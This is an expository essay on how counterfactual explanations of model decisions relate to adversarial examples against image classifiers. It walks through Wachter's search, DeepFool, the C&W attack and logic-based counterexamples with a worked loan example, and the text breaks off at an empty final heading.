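# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples: how they are related

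## What the two are and where they came from

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for a machine-learning model to reach another decision about them. For example, a bank's model would have approved their loan if their income had been higher. An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, that a model gets wrong after someone has changed it so slightly that people hardly notice. Writers disagree on whether the error or the smallness of the change defines it. Counterfactual explanations come from work on law and on making automated decisions understandable, while adversarial examples come from work on the security and reliability of software. Yet a program can find both in much the same way, by searching near an input for another input that the model classifies differently.

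### A loan form and a photograph

Both ideas concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe a bank customer, Alice, who applies for a mortgage with a form listing her income, credit score, education and age. The classifier's score function turns these four entries into a single number. Suppose the bank approves every form that scores 0.5 or more and refuses Alice because hers scores 0.44. The possible forms that score exactly 0.5 make up the decision boundary, and a change that carries her form across it flips the decision. The changed form is a counterfactual, though writers usually keep that word for the nearest such form. Whether the bank was right to refuse Alice depends on her true label, which is whether she would have repaid the loan. Only later events could settle that.

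A photograph is like a form with many more entries. Each pixel contributes at least one number for its brightness, so a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 numbers, and a colour photograph can have hundreds of thousands. An image classifier computes a number for every class and outputs the class with the largest. The boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" is therefore where those two numbers are equal. To find a photograph's true label, we ask competent people what it shows.

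Defining the nearest counterfactual requires a distance function, a rule for measuring how large a change is. Alice's form doesn't supply one. Verma and colleagues imagine the bank advising her to earn $10,000 more or get a master's degree. Which change is smaller depends on an exchange rate between dollars and degrees that somebody has to choose. The same problem arises with photographs. Brightening every pixel by one barely visible step is a much smaller change than turning a single pixel black if the rule measures the largest change to any one pixel, but a larger change if the rule counts how many pixels changed.

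The data manifold is the region of the input space where realistic inputs lie. Most grids of pixel values look like television static, and photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all grids. Realistic loan forms also fill only part of their input space. A classifier can score a form that gives an age of nineteen and three completed degrees, but a real applicant is unlikely to submit one. Verma and colleagues draw two routes by which a refused applicant might cross the decision boundary, a short one that leaves the manifold and a longer one that stays on it. Both end at inputs that the model approves, and a search that minimises distance alone takes the short one.

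### How adversarial examples arose

Engineers had long assumed that a tiny change to a picture would not change a good classifier's output, since a tiny change does not turn one kind of object into another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples" for what they found. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked another label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range of brightness. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered version that the network got wrong and that the eye could hardly tell from the original. In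 one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich, whatever it showed. The average alteration was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits to check whether any disturbance would make the networks fail. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while alterations found by search, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, left none. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

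Some of the altered images also misled networks other than the one they were made for. When images made to mislead one small network were shown to a second with fewer units, it got 20.3 per cent of them wrong, though larger random noise caused it no errors. The rate was far lower for some other pairs of networks in the same experiment. But some images carried over even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the accidents of one training run.

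A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a cause. A linear score function multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every entry changes by the same small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change raises the score, so with *n* entries and weights of average size *m*, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*. If ε is 0.007 and *m* is 0.01, the score rises by only 0.00028 on a form with four entries, but by 7 on a photograph with 100,000 entries. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that engineers build them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

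The argument led to a quick way of making adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method. The method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves all the pixels one small step in the direction that increases it. In the field's standard illustration, a network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a step about as large as the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

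Goodfellow and colleagues also used the recipe to defend against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, one trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels, so that small changes no longer flip its output. On handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two kinds of noise. This fits the earlier finding that random changes seldom point in the directions where the model is weak. When the retrained network erred, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent, so it fell well short of a fully robust model, one whose output rarely flips under any change below a stated size.

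The method has held up better than the linear theory behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports how often a network departs from linear behaviour along a path away from an image. If the linear theory were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie within one linear segment. In the measurements they lie in different segments, and the path crosses more breaks in the adversarial direction than in a random one. More rival accounts have appeared since, and they disagree about whether adversarial examples reflect a fault in the model at all.

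### How counterfactual explanations arose

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by telling people which facts about them it had depended on. Their example tells an applicant, "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000," and adds that the bank would have offered the loan had the income been £45,000. Lawyers and computer scientists who wanted automated decisions explained had mostly assumed that this meant showing how the model works inside. Wachter and her colleagues thought this hopeless as a way of informing the public, since even their toy network for predicting law students' grades had 941 weights, and networks in use had millions. Companies also want to keep their models secret.

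Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a forerunner by David Martens and Foster Provost, a method for finding the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult. It worked only by deleting words from documents, and Wachter and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any input containing numbers.

They took the general idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In philosophy, a counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so", and nothing that actually happens seems to make such a sentence true or false. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a rule in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Setting aside the case where A is impossible, the sentence is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world, meaning that it departs less from the facts, than any world with A but without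 C. Lewis's *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* considers the claim that he would find a penny if he checked his pocket for one. If there is a penny in the pocket, worlds where the pocket is empty differ from ours for no good reason, so we can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits Robert Stalnaker with much the same account in 1968 and quotes an even earlier version from 1964.

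Lewis's account depends on what "closer" means. He took overall similarity between worlds, a balance of many respects of likeness, as an undefined starting point, and he thought its vagueness neither could nor should be removed entirely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, New York and San Francisco are alike in cost of living but unlike in topography. The distance function has the same problem.

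Wachter and colleagues replaced possible worlds with inputs, and similarity with a distance function. The closest possible world becomes the nearest input for which the model gives the desired output. This changes the counterfactual in two ways. First, it is now about the model and need not be true of anything else. In the same way, if someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, being a Capricorn explains the trust, even though it makes nobody trustworthy. Second, it holds every other feature of the input constant and doesn't account for how changing one fact would change others. A real Alice who took another degree, for example, would also be older when she finished it.

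Counterfactual explanations were originally meant to help people in three ways. People can use them to understand why a decision was made. They can also use them to contest the decision, for instance if they learn that a bank refused them because of an income figure it had recorded wrongly. Finally, they can find out what to change to get a better decision next time, which later writers call recourse.

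Their law-school network gives a clearer example of contesting a decision. They searched for changes that would bring five students' predicted grades to the average. For three students, the search changed only the entrance-exam score. For the other two, both black, it also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the model's output depended on race. But as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

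Recourse is the most demanding of the three uses. The change must be actionable, meaning that the person could make it, but the nearest counterfactual may alter something that nobody can change. The bank must also still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

### What the law now says

Wachter and colleagues made their 2017 proposal in response to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect. They argued that the regulation created no binding right to have automated decisions explained, although many commentators believed it did. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only once, in a recital, a part of the preamble without legal force. As they read it, the binding articles required only a general overview of how the system works. They offered counterfactual explanations as something companies could provide cheaply, beyond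 the legal minimum.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Court held that the regulation gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result in her own case. A complex formula would not satisfy that right, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

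The Court of Justice of the European Union said the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual of this kind in a profiling case, but the judgment does not oblige companies to give one, and it does not mention the nearest change or any method for finding it. The Court also linked the right with understanding and contesting a decision. It did not rely on the third of the 2017 uses, helping people to do better next time.

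The judgment makes accuracy more important, because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". According to the Austrian court, the information the woman received suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. If companies start to meet this duty by stating how different data would have changed the outcome, it will matter a good deal whether those statements reflect what the model responds to.

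### The puzzle

There is reason to doubt that they always do. To produce the sentence about the £45,000 income, a program starts from the refused application and looks for the nearest input on the other side of the decision boundary. A program does the same to produce an image that is classified as an ostrich, starting from a photograph of something else. Wachter and colleagues noticed this and called the altered image "a counterfactual by a different name".

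The difference also doesn't depend on whether the input is a form or a photograph. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan form that includes a question about pets. An applicant who was refused would be accepted with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, or by claiming to have two more pets than they do. The first change sounds like a reason for the refusal, and the second like a trick. The same kind of search can find either one, just as it can find both a reason for a bank to give an applicant and faint noise that makes a network misread a picture.

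## The view that they are the same object

When Wachter and colleagues wrote of "a counterfactual by a different name", they were referring to the definition in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), where an adversarial perturbation of an image is the smallest change that alters the label a classifier gives it. This definition does not include what the image actually shows or why anyone would want to alter it. If the image is replaced with a loan application, it becomes the definition of a counterfactual, provided that both definitions measure the change with the same distance function.

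Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, made a thesis of the remark and called the two "formally equivalent". Write x for the original input, x′ for an altered one, d(x, x′) for the distance between them, and y′ for some class other than the one the model gives x. Both kinds of search then solve the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) among all the inputs x′ that the model puts in class y′.

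From there the argument for identity is short.

1. A counterfactual to x is the nearest input to x that the model puts in another class.
2. An adversarial example for x is the nearest input to x that the model puts in another class.
3. Therefore a counterfactual to x and an adversarial example for x are the same thing.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is the usual definition, so the conclusion depends on premise 2. Engineering practice supports that premise. Many engineers who attack models compute exactly what it describes, or try to, and some state it as their definition.

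Browne and Swift treat the distance d as a setting of the method. In their view, changing d changes which x′ the method returns, but not what kind of thing x′ is. The identity view is therefore best put as a conditional: if the same distance is used for both, the counterfactual and the adversarial example coincide. The two fields measure distance differently, and lawyers and attackers prefer different distances, but that is not an objection to the conditional. Browne and Swift do think explanations differ from attacks in whether the altered features mean anything to people, but they place this difference outside the mathematics.

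### Three ways to solve one problem

The shared problem is awkward to solve directly, because "the model puts x′ in class y′" is either true or false. A program that improves x′ in small steps needs to know whether its last step helped, and a yes or no rarely tells it. The score function does. In what follows f(x) is the score of a model with two classes, which approves when the score is above 0 and refuses when it is below. (Alice's bank worked with a probability and a threshold of 0.5. For the commonest kind of model, a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so nothing changes but the scale.)

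The debate centres on three methods. The first is from Wachter and colleagues, the second is DeepFool, and the third, usually shortened to C&W, is from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

| Method | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′), for larger and larger λ |
| DeepFool | x′ = x + r, where r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖² |
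| C&W attack | the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) + c·ℓ(x′), for the smallest c that works |

Here s is the score we want, so (f(x′) − s)² measures how badly x′ misses it. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts compared with a change to the form. With a small λ the program hardly changes the form, so it solves the problem, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues point out that this reverses the training of a network, because the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, rather than adjusting the weights until fixed data give the right outputs. Any optimiser that can train the network can also run the search. They used Adam, a standard one, starting from several random points and keeping the best result.

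DeepFool has no such weight to tune. Suppose the score function is linear, and let w be the list of its weights and ‖w‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The decision boundary is then flat (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three), and the shortest way across runs in the direction of w. The formula for r gives the exact multiple of w that reaches the boundary. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature at the current point. It takes a step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label flips. Because this usually ends on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to cross it. If there are more than two classes, DeepFool finds the other class whose boundary is nearest and steps toward it.

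DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change to a network's input that alters its classification, but it comes closer than earlier methods. On one network for handwritten digits, its average change was 20 per cent of the length of the image (taken, like w, as a list of numbers). The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 averaged 25 per cent and took more than four seconds per image, compared with about a tenth of a second for DeepFool.

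Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Their attack succeeded on every image. The loss ℓ(x′) in their objective is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class outscores the class the attacker wants, or 0 once the wanted class is ahead. They chose it after trying seven losses on 1,000 random cases. The best and worst differed by a factor of three, and earlier work had mostly recommended the worst. The number c has the same role as λ in the counterfactual search. On the digits, values of c below 0.1 rarely produced a flip, while values above 1 always did but with larger changes than necessary, so the program searches for the smallest c that works. A further condition, which the table omits, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

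Two of these three methods, the 2013 search for adversarial examples and the 2017 method for counterfactual explanations, minimise a penalty for changing the input plus a penalty for failing to change the output. As Carlini and Wagner write it, the 2013 search minimised c·d(x, x′) plus a loss. Replacing that loss with a squared difference from a target score, and moving the weight from the distance to the squared difference, gives the formula that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017.

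### A worked example

A bank might score applicants with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, each in units of €10,000. An applicant with €10,000 of each, x = (1, 1), scores −3, and the bank refuses them. The weights are w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25. Distance is Euclidean (straight-line).

DeepFool needs one step. The formula gives r = (3/25) × (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which is €3,600 more income and €4,800 more savings. The new form, (1.36, 1.48), scores exactly 0, and the extra 2 per cent moves it across the decision boundary.

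For the counterfactual search it helps to move the weight to the other term, and minimise f(x′)² + λ‖r‖², where r is again the change. Dividing by λ brings back the 2017 form with 1/λ where λ stood, so in this version the program has to lower λ rather than raise it. The score after the change is 3r₁ + 4r₂ − 3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means that

(3r₁ + 4r₂ − 3)w + λr = 0.

So r must be a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives r = 3w/(λ + 25). The applicant's new score is −3λ/(λ + 25).

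| λ | Change to income and savings | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.18, 0.24) | −1.5 |
| 1 | (0.346, 0.462) | −0.115 |
| 0.1 | (0.359, 0.478) | −0.012 |
| approaching 0 | approaching (0.36, 0.48) | approaching 0 |

For every λ above 0, the search moves in the same direction as DeepFool but stops short of the boundary, so the score is still negative and the bank would still refuse. This happens because, close to the target, moving further reduces the squared error by less than it increases the distance penalty. Setting λ to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because distance then no longer matters and all points on the boundary are equally good. As λ shrinks towards 0, the search's result approaches DeepFool's point. In practice, one can aim slightly past the boundary. With a target score of 0.1 instead of 0, any λ below about 0.83 produces a form that the bank approves.

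The C&W attack reaches the point exactly if c is large enough. With two classes, we can treat f as the score for approval and −f as the score for refusal, so the loss is −2f while the bank refuses and 0 afterwards. The example ignores the limits on pixel values and uses squared distance, as Carlini and Wagner do in the Euclidean version of their attack. The best change is again some multiple t of w, and up to the boundary the objective is 25t² + c(6 − 50t), which falls until t = c. If c is 0.05, the search stops at (0.15, 0.20), well short of the boundary. If c is 0.12 or more, the objective falls all the way to the boundary, at t = 0.12, and rises beyond it because only the distance term remains. The minimum is then at 0.12 × (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48). This search reaches the boundary because its loss stays steep right up to it, whereas the squared loss in the other search flattens out there.

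Even the refinements of the two methods correspond. Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker set a margin, so that the model makes its mistake with confidence. An attack with a margin of 2 over the rival class and a counterfactual search with a target score of 1 both approach a change of (0.48, 0.64).

### The theorems

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that this agreement is no accident of the numbers. They call the search of Wachter and colleagues SCFE, for "score counterfactual explanations", and put the weight λ on the distance, as in the example. (Their text speaks of increasing λ, which is right only for the 2017 form.) Let m = s − f(x) be the amount by which the score has to rise. For a linear score function, the change that SCFE makes is

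r = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

Their first theorem compares this with the C&W attack and puts a ceiling on the distance between the two results:

‖x(SCFE) − x(C&W)‖ ≤ ‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the matrix of products of each weight with every weight. The second theorem does the same for DeepFool, with + (f(x)/‖w‖²)I in place of − cI. The derivations of the theorems also show that, as λ approaches 0, SCFE returns the same point as C&W if c = m/‖w‖², and the same point as DeepFool if the target score s is 0. In the example, m/‖w‖² is 3/25, or 0.12, which is the value of c at which the attack first reached the boundary.

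For C&W, the condition is stricter than necessary. The proof by Pawelczyk and colleagues takes the attack's change to be c·w, which holds only until the change reaches the boundary. With c = 1 in the example, that formula gives the applicant a change of (3, 4) and a score of 22, while the true minimum stays at (0.36, 0.48). The two methods therefore agree for any large enough c, which makes the identity view slightly stronger than Pawelczyk and colleagues claimed.

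The upper bounds are much less useful than the equivalence. Both methods move along w, so in the example the actual gap between SCFE and either attack is 5 times the difference between 3/(λ + 25) and 0.12. At λ = 1 the gap is 0.023, while the upper bound, with the usual measure of a matrix's size, is 14.4. At λ = 0.1 the gap shrinks to 0.002 and the bound grows to 149. The bound is this loose because the matrix in its formula has to allow for directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. As λ goes to 0, the bound goes to infinity even though the two results become the same.

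Pawelczyk and colleagues also observe, correctly, that the results should lie closer together when the applicant starts nearer the boundary, but this would be true even of methods with little in common. For example, an applicant who scores −0.3 needs a change of length 0.06. Two methods that each move the form by 0.06, in any direction, cannot end up more than 0.12 apart.

The version published at the AISTATS conference is the better one to consult for the theorems. The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues drops a factor of 1/λ in the appendix and so wrongly gives the optimal λ as ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). In the example, this is about 1.04. With that λ, the search ends at a score of −0.12, and the applicant still doesn't get the loan.

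The remaining result concerns methods that look for realistic changes. These methods use two networks trained on real cases. An encoder compresses a form into a short code, and a decoder turns a code back into a form. The program alters the code, decodes it and checks the model's output, widening its search around the original code until the output flips. Martin Pawelczyk and two other colleagues proposed such a method for counterfactuals in 2020, called C-CHVAE. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues proposed one for attacks in 2018, called NAE, for "natural adversarial example". The two problems are identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE drops its list of protected features, which it would otherwise hold constant.

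Because the parts are the same, the proof only substitutes one symbol for another and takes a few lines. A companion lemma bounds the distance between the resulting forms by L times the sum of the two search radii, where L is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a difference between codes. This bound follows simply from both searches starting at the same place.

### The experiments

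The theorems leave open whether the programs agree on real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets. Adult has records of 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the model predicts whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score function, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. The models were right between 71 and 85 per cent of the time. For people whose records were held back from training, the programs then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable output into a favourable one.

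To compare two methods, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The last column below gives the range of correlations for pairs of different kinds of methods, such as SCFE, which follows the gradient, and NAE, which searches with a decoder.

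| Data and model | SCFE and C&W | SCFE and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE | Pairs of different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
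| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

On COMPAS and Adult, the two datasets in the main paper, agreement is 0.88 to 0.97 between gradient-based methods and 0.90 to 1.00 between generative methods, but only 0.57 to 0.86 when a gradient-based method is paired with a generative one. The contrast is wider on German Credit, in the appendix, where agreement falls as low as 0.44.

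Every number in the table compares a counterfactual method with an attack, and the agreement depends on how the two methods search. SCFE resembles DeepFool much more than it resembles NAE, though DeepFool and NAE are both attacks. C-CHVAE resembles NAE more than it resembles C&W. This is roughly what the identity view would predict. If counterfactuals and adversarial examples were different kinds of thing, one might expect their outputs to differ, but methods from the same search family return very similar results. A comparison of SCFE with C-CHVAE would also have been useful. If two counterfactual methods agree only at 0.6, then agreement of 0.6 between a counterfactual method and an attack is not evidence of a difference between the fields.

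Individual results also vary around the averages. For SCFE and NAE on COMPAS with logistic regression, the mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the two methods rank the features in nearly the same order for some defendants and quite differently for others.

A rank correlation can be perfect even when two changes differ in size. In the worked example, (0.18, 0.24) and (0.36, 0.48) both rank savings above income, so they correlate perfectly, though the first does not change the decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues also counted how often two methods produced results within a small distance of each other, and by that measure too, SCFE was closest to DeepFool and C&W.

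Logistic regression has a linear score function, so all three gradient-based methods should move exactly along w, and the correlation should be 1. In the table's logistic regression rows, it is between 0.88 and 0.95. The definitions can't explain this difference, so it must come from how the programs run. For example, Adam rescales the step for each feature separately, so a search that stops before it converges can end some distance from the line along w. The correlations for the neural networks are at least as high, even though the theory holds only approximately for them.

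### One field's tools in the other's hands

If the two problems are the same, methods from each field should work in the other. Wachter and colleagues expected this in 2017, and recent work supports them. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals while a model is being trained. It picks the one with the largest change within a set limit and trains the model on it as an adversarial example. The adversarial examples come "essentially for free", and the model becomes more robust. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses adversarial attacks to help produce counterfactual explanations for models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. Attacks on these models are good at finding links that change the output when added. The method combines these additions with the link deletions that counterfactual explanations of graphs have traditionally relied on.

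Others find the overlap a nuisance. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) wanted counterfactual images that a person could learn from, and note that the standard gradient-based methods tend to return adversarial examples. Their solution also resembles an attack, but on a compressed representation of the image.

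None of these projects has to assume that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same object in order to use methods from one field in the other. *Counterfactual Training* itself distinguishes them by the size of the change. Freiesleben writes both searches as a single equation but denies that this settles whether they are the same. On this view, a definition must state what makes something a member of a class, which a method of finding members does not do.

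### Where the agreement comes from

Some of the agreement that Pawelczyk and colleagues found between explanations and attacks may come from how they set up the comparison. They measured every change by the same Euclidean distance, although Wachter and colleagues recommend a different, weighted distance because it alters fewer features. They also let both sides change every feature, including age and race, "for fair comparison" with the attacks. Other writers hold that explanations differ from attacks in exactly these two respects, the distance used and the features allowed to change.

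The worked example shows the effect of the second choice. Suppose the applicant cannot save any more, so only income may change. The counterfactual is then €10,000 more income, a change of (1, 0). An attacker who can type anything into the form can still make the change (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. The two altered forms are 0.8 apart, so they are further from each other than the attacker's form is from the original.

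Pawelczyk and colleagues reply that such limits fit easily into their analysis, since one can leave the fixed features out when computing the gradient. That is correct, and DeepFool also returns (1, 0) under the same limit. This is again the conditional version of the identity view, in which the two are the same point given the same distance and the same permitted changes. The view holds only because its conditions now include everything that might distinguish the two. The experiments don't show whether people who explain decisions and people who attack models would ever choose the same conditions, because the experimenters chose them for both.

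Carlini and Wagner offer some support for the assumption that the model is linear near the input. They found that the network's score for the target class rose almost linearly along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of digits and of small colour photographs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* showed that such a path crosses many separate linear pieces of the model, but the score can still rise almost linearly across them.

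On a strongly curved boundary there may be several nearby crossing points, and two programs can find different ones. This is only weak evidence against the identity view, because two runs of the same counterfactual search can also find different points, which is why Wachter and colleagues start theirs from several places.

Attackers' own practice is a bigger problem for premise 2. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda that a network classified as a gibbon, does not look for the nearest input in another class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how far it overshoots on GoogLeNet, the type of network in the panda illustration. A step large enough to mislead the network on 90 per cent of images was about 25 times as long as DeepFool's average change. If an adversarial example had to be the nearest input in another class, the panda, the best-known adversarial example,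 would almost certainly not qualify.

Attackers count an image that misleads the network as a success, even if a smaller change would have sufficed. This makes it hard to defend the view by calling the fast method a rough approximation to finding the nearest such image. The natural fix is to weaken the premise and say that an adversarial example is *a* near input in another class, not necessarily the nearest. The nearest counterfactual will then be an adversarial example whenever it is near enough, but many adversarial examples will not be nearest counterfactuals, so the two categories overlap but are not identical.

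Carlini and Wagner's definition also departs from premise 2. It requires a similar input to which the model gives some chosen label other than the *correct* label of the original. DeepFool's definition, which Wachter and colleagues had in view, requires only a label other than the one the model gave the original. The two requirements are equivalent when the model classifies the original image correctly, but they differ when it does not. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80 per cent of the time, the easiest attack in the other 20 per cent of cases requires no change. The unaltered image then counts as a successful attack, but it cannot be its own counterfactual because the model's output has not changed. The nearest input that does change the output may be one that the model classifies correctly.

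## The view from formal logic: explanations and adversarial examples determine each other

Some logicians argue that explanations and adversarial examples are distinct but determine each other, so anyone who knew all the reasons for a prediction could work out every way of overturning it, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved the central theorem in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019).

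The explanations in this theorem are sufficient reasons, not counterfactual explanations. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any one value would lose the guarantee, so a prediction can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

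### Waiting for a table

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model, built from a textbook's data, that advises whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. Its five rules use four of the ten features in the data. The model advises waiting if the estimated wait is an hour or less and at least one of two conditions holds: the restaurant has some customers but isn't full, or it is a weekend and the prices are below the top bracket. Otherwise it advises against waiting.

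The left-hand column below lists this model's two sufficient reasons for waiting, and the top row lists its three counterexamples. Each cell names the feature on which the reason and the counterexample conflict.

| | Wait over an hour | Weekday; empty or full | Top prices; empty or full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some customers; wait an hour at most | wait | customers | customers |
| Weekend; lower prices; wait an hour at most | wait | day | prices |

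The theorem is that every sufficient reason for a prediction conflicts with every counterexample to it, so no cell in such a table is ever empty. To prove this, let E be a sufficient reason and C a counterexample.

1. Every input that contains C gets some other prediction.
2. So an input that gets the original prediction does not contain C.
3. Every input that contains E gets the original prediction.
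4. So no input contains both E and C.

If E and C did not conflict, we could build an input that contains both by copying the values from each and filling in the rest with any values. Step 4 rules this out. The proof assumes only that the model gives each input a single output and that every combination of values counts as an input.

To get the counterexamples from the sufficient reasons, we contradict every reason using no more conditions than necessary. A wait of over an hour contradicts both reasons, so it is a counterexample by itself. If we leave the wait alone, we can contradict the first reason only by making the restaurant empty or full, and the second only by making it a weekday or raising the prices. Combining the first change with either of the other two gives the remaining two counterexamples. Any other combination that contradicts both reasons contains one of these three. The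 same procedure recovers the reasons from the counterexamples. Contradicting the first counterexample requires a wait of at most an hour. Adding either some customers, or a weekend with lower prices, contradicts the other two and gives one of the original reasons.

This works only with complete lists. A single counterexample shows that every sufficient reason must contradict it on at least one feature, but not which one. A model with many features can have exponentially many counterexamples and sufficient reasons.

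### From counterexamples to adversarial examples

A counterexample is near or far only relative to a particular input. Ignatiev and colleagues take an actual input, find the closest counterexample, and overwrite only the features that the counterexample specifies. In one example, the input is a weekday visit to a French restaurant with top prices, some customers and a wait of at most ten minutes, and the model advises waiting. Since it is already a weekday and the prices are already high, one change is enough to reach any of the three counterexamples. The wait can grow to over an hour, the restaurant can empty, or it can fill up. These changes are equally close if the distance function counts altered features. If it counts steps along each scale, a full restaurant is closer than a wait of over an hour, because there are other brackets between a ten-minute wait and one of over an hour.

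The result is the nearest input that the model classifies differently, so finding it is the same minimisation problem as in the identity view. Ignatiev and colleagues call this input an adversarial example. But "if the restaurant had been full, the advice would have been not to wait" is an ordinary counterfactual explanation and doesn't seem like an attack.

Their experiments used neural networks trained to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. The program picks a set of pixel values and uses a solver to check whether they guarantee the prediction. If they don't, the solver returns an image that gets the other label, and the program removes every pixel value from this image that isn't needed to guarantee that label. The remaining values form a counterexample, and the next set the program picks must conflict with all the counterexamples found so far. To keep the lists manageable, the experiments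 made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary, 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6.

For the 5, each of the 20 pixels was a sufficient reason by itself, meaning that if it was black, the network's answer stayed "5" whatever the other 19 were. The only counterexample therefore had to contradict all 20 reasons by making the whole patch white, and the network classified the resulting image as a 6. For the 6, there were seven one-pixel reasons and one counterexample, an all-black patch. This example illustrates a theorem that was already proved, in about its simplest case. The adversarial example is also odd because 20 pixels changing from black to white is easy to see. Ignatiev and colleagues chose the patch because its pixels should matter to the difference between a 5 and a 6, so a person might well read the new image as a 6 too.

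### Reasons for a single decision

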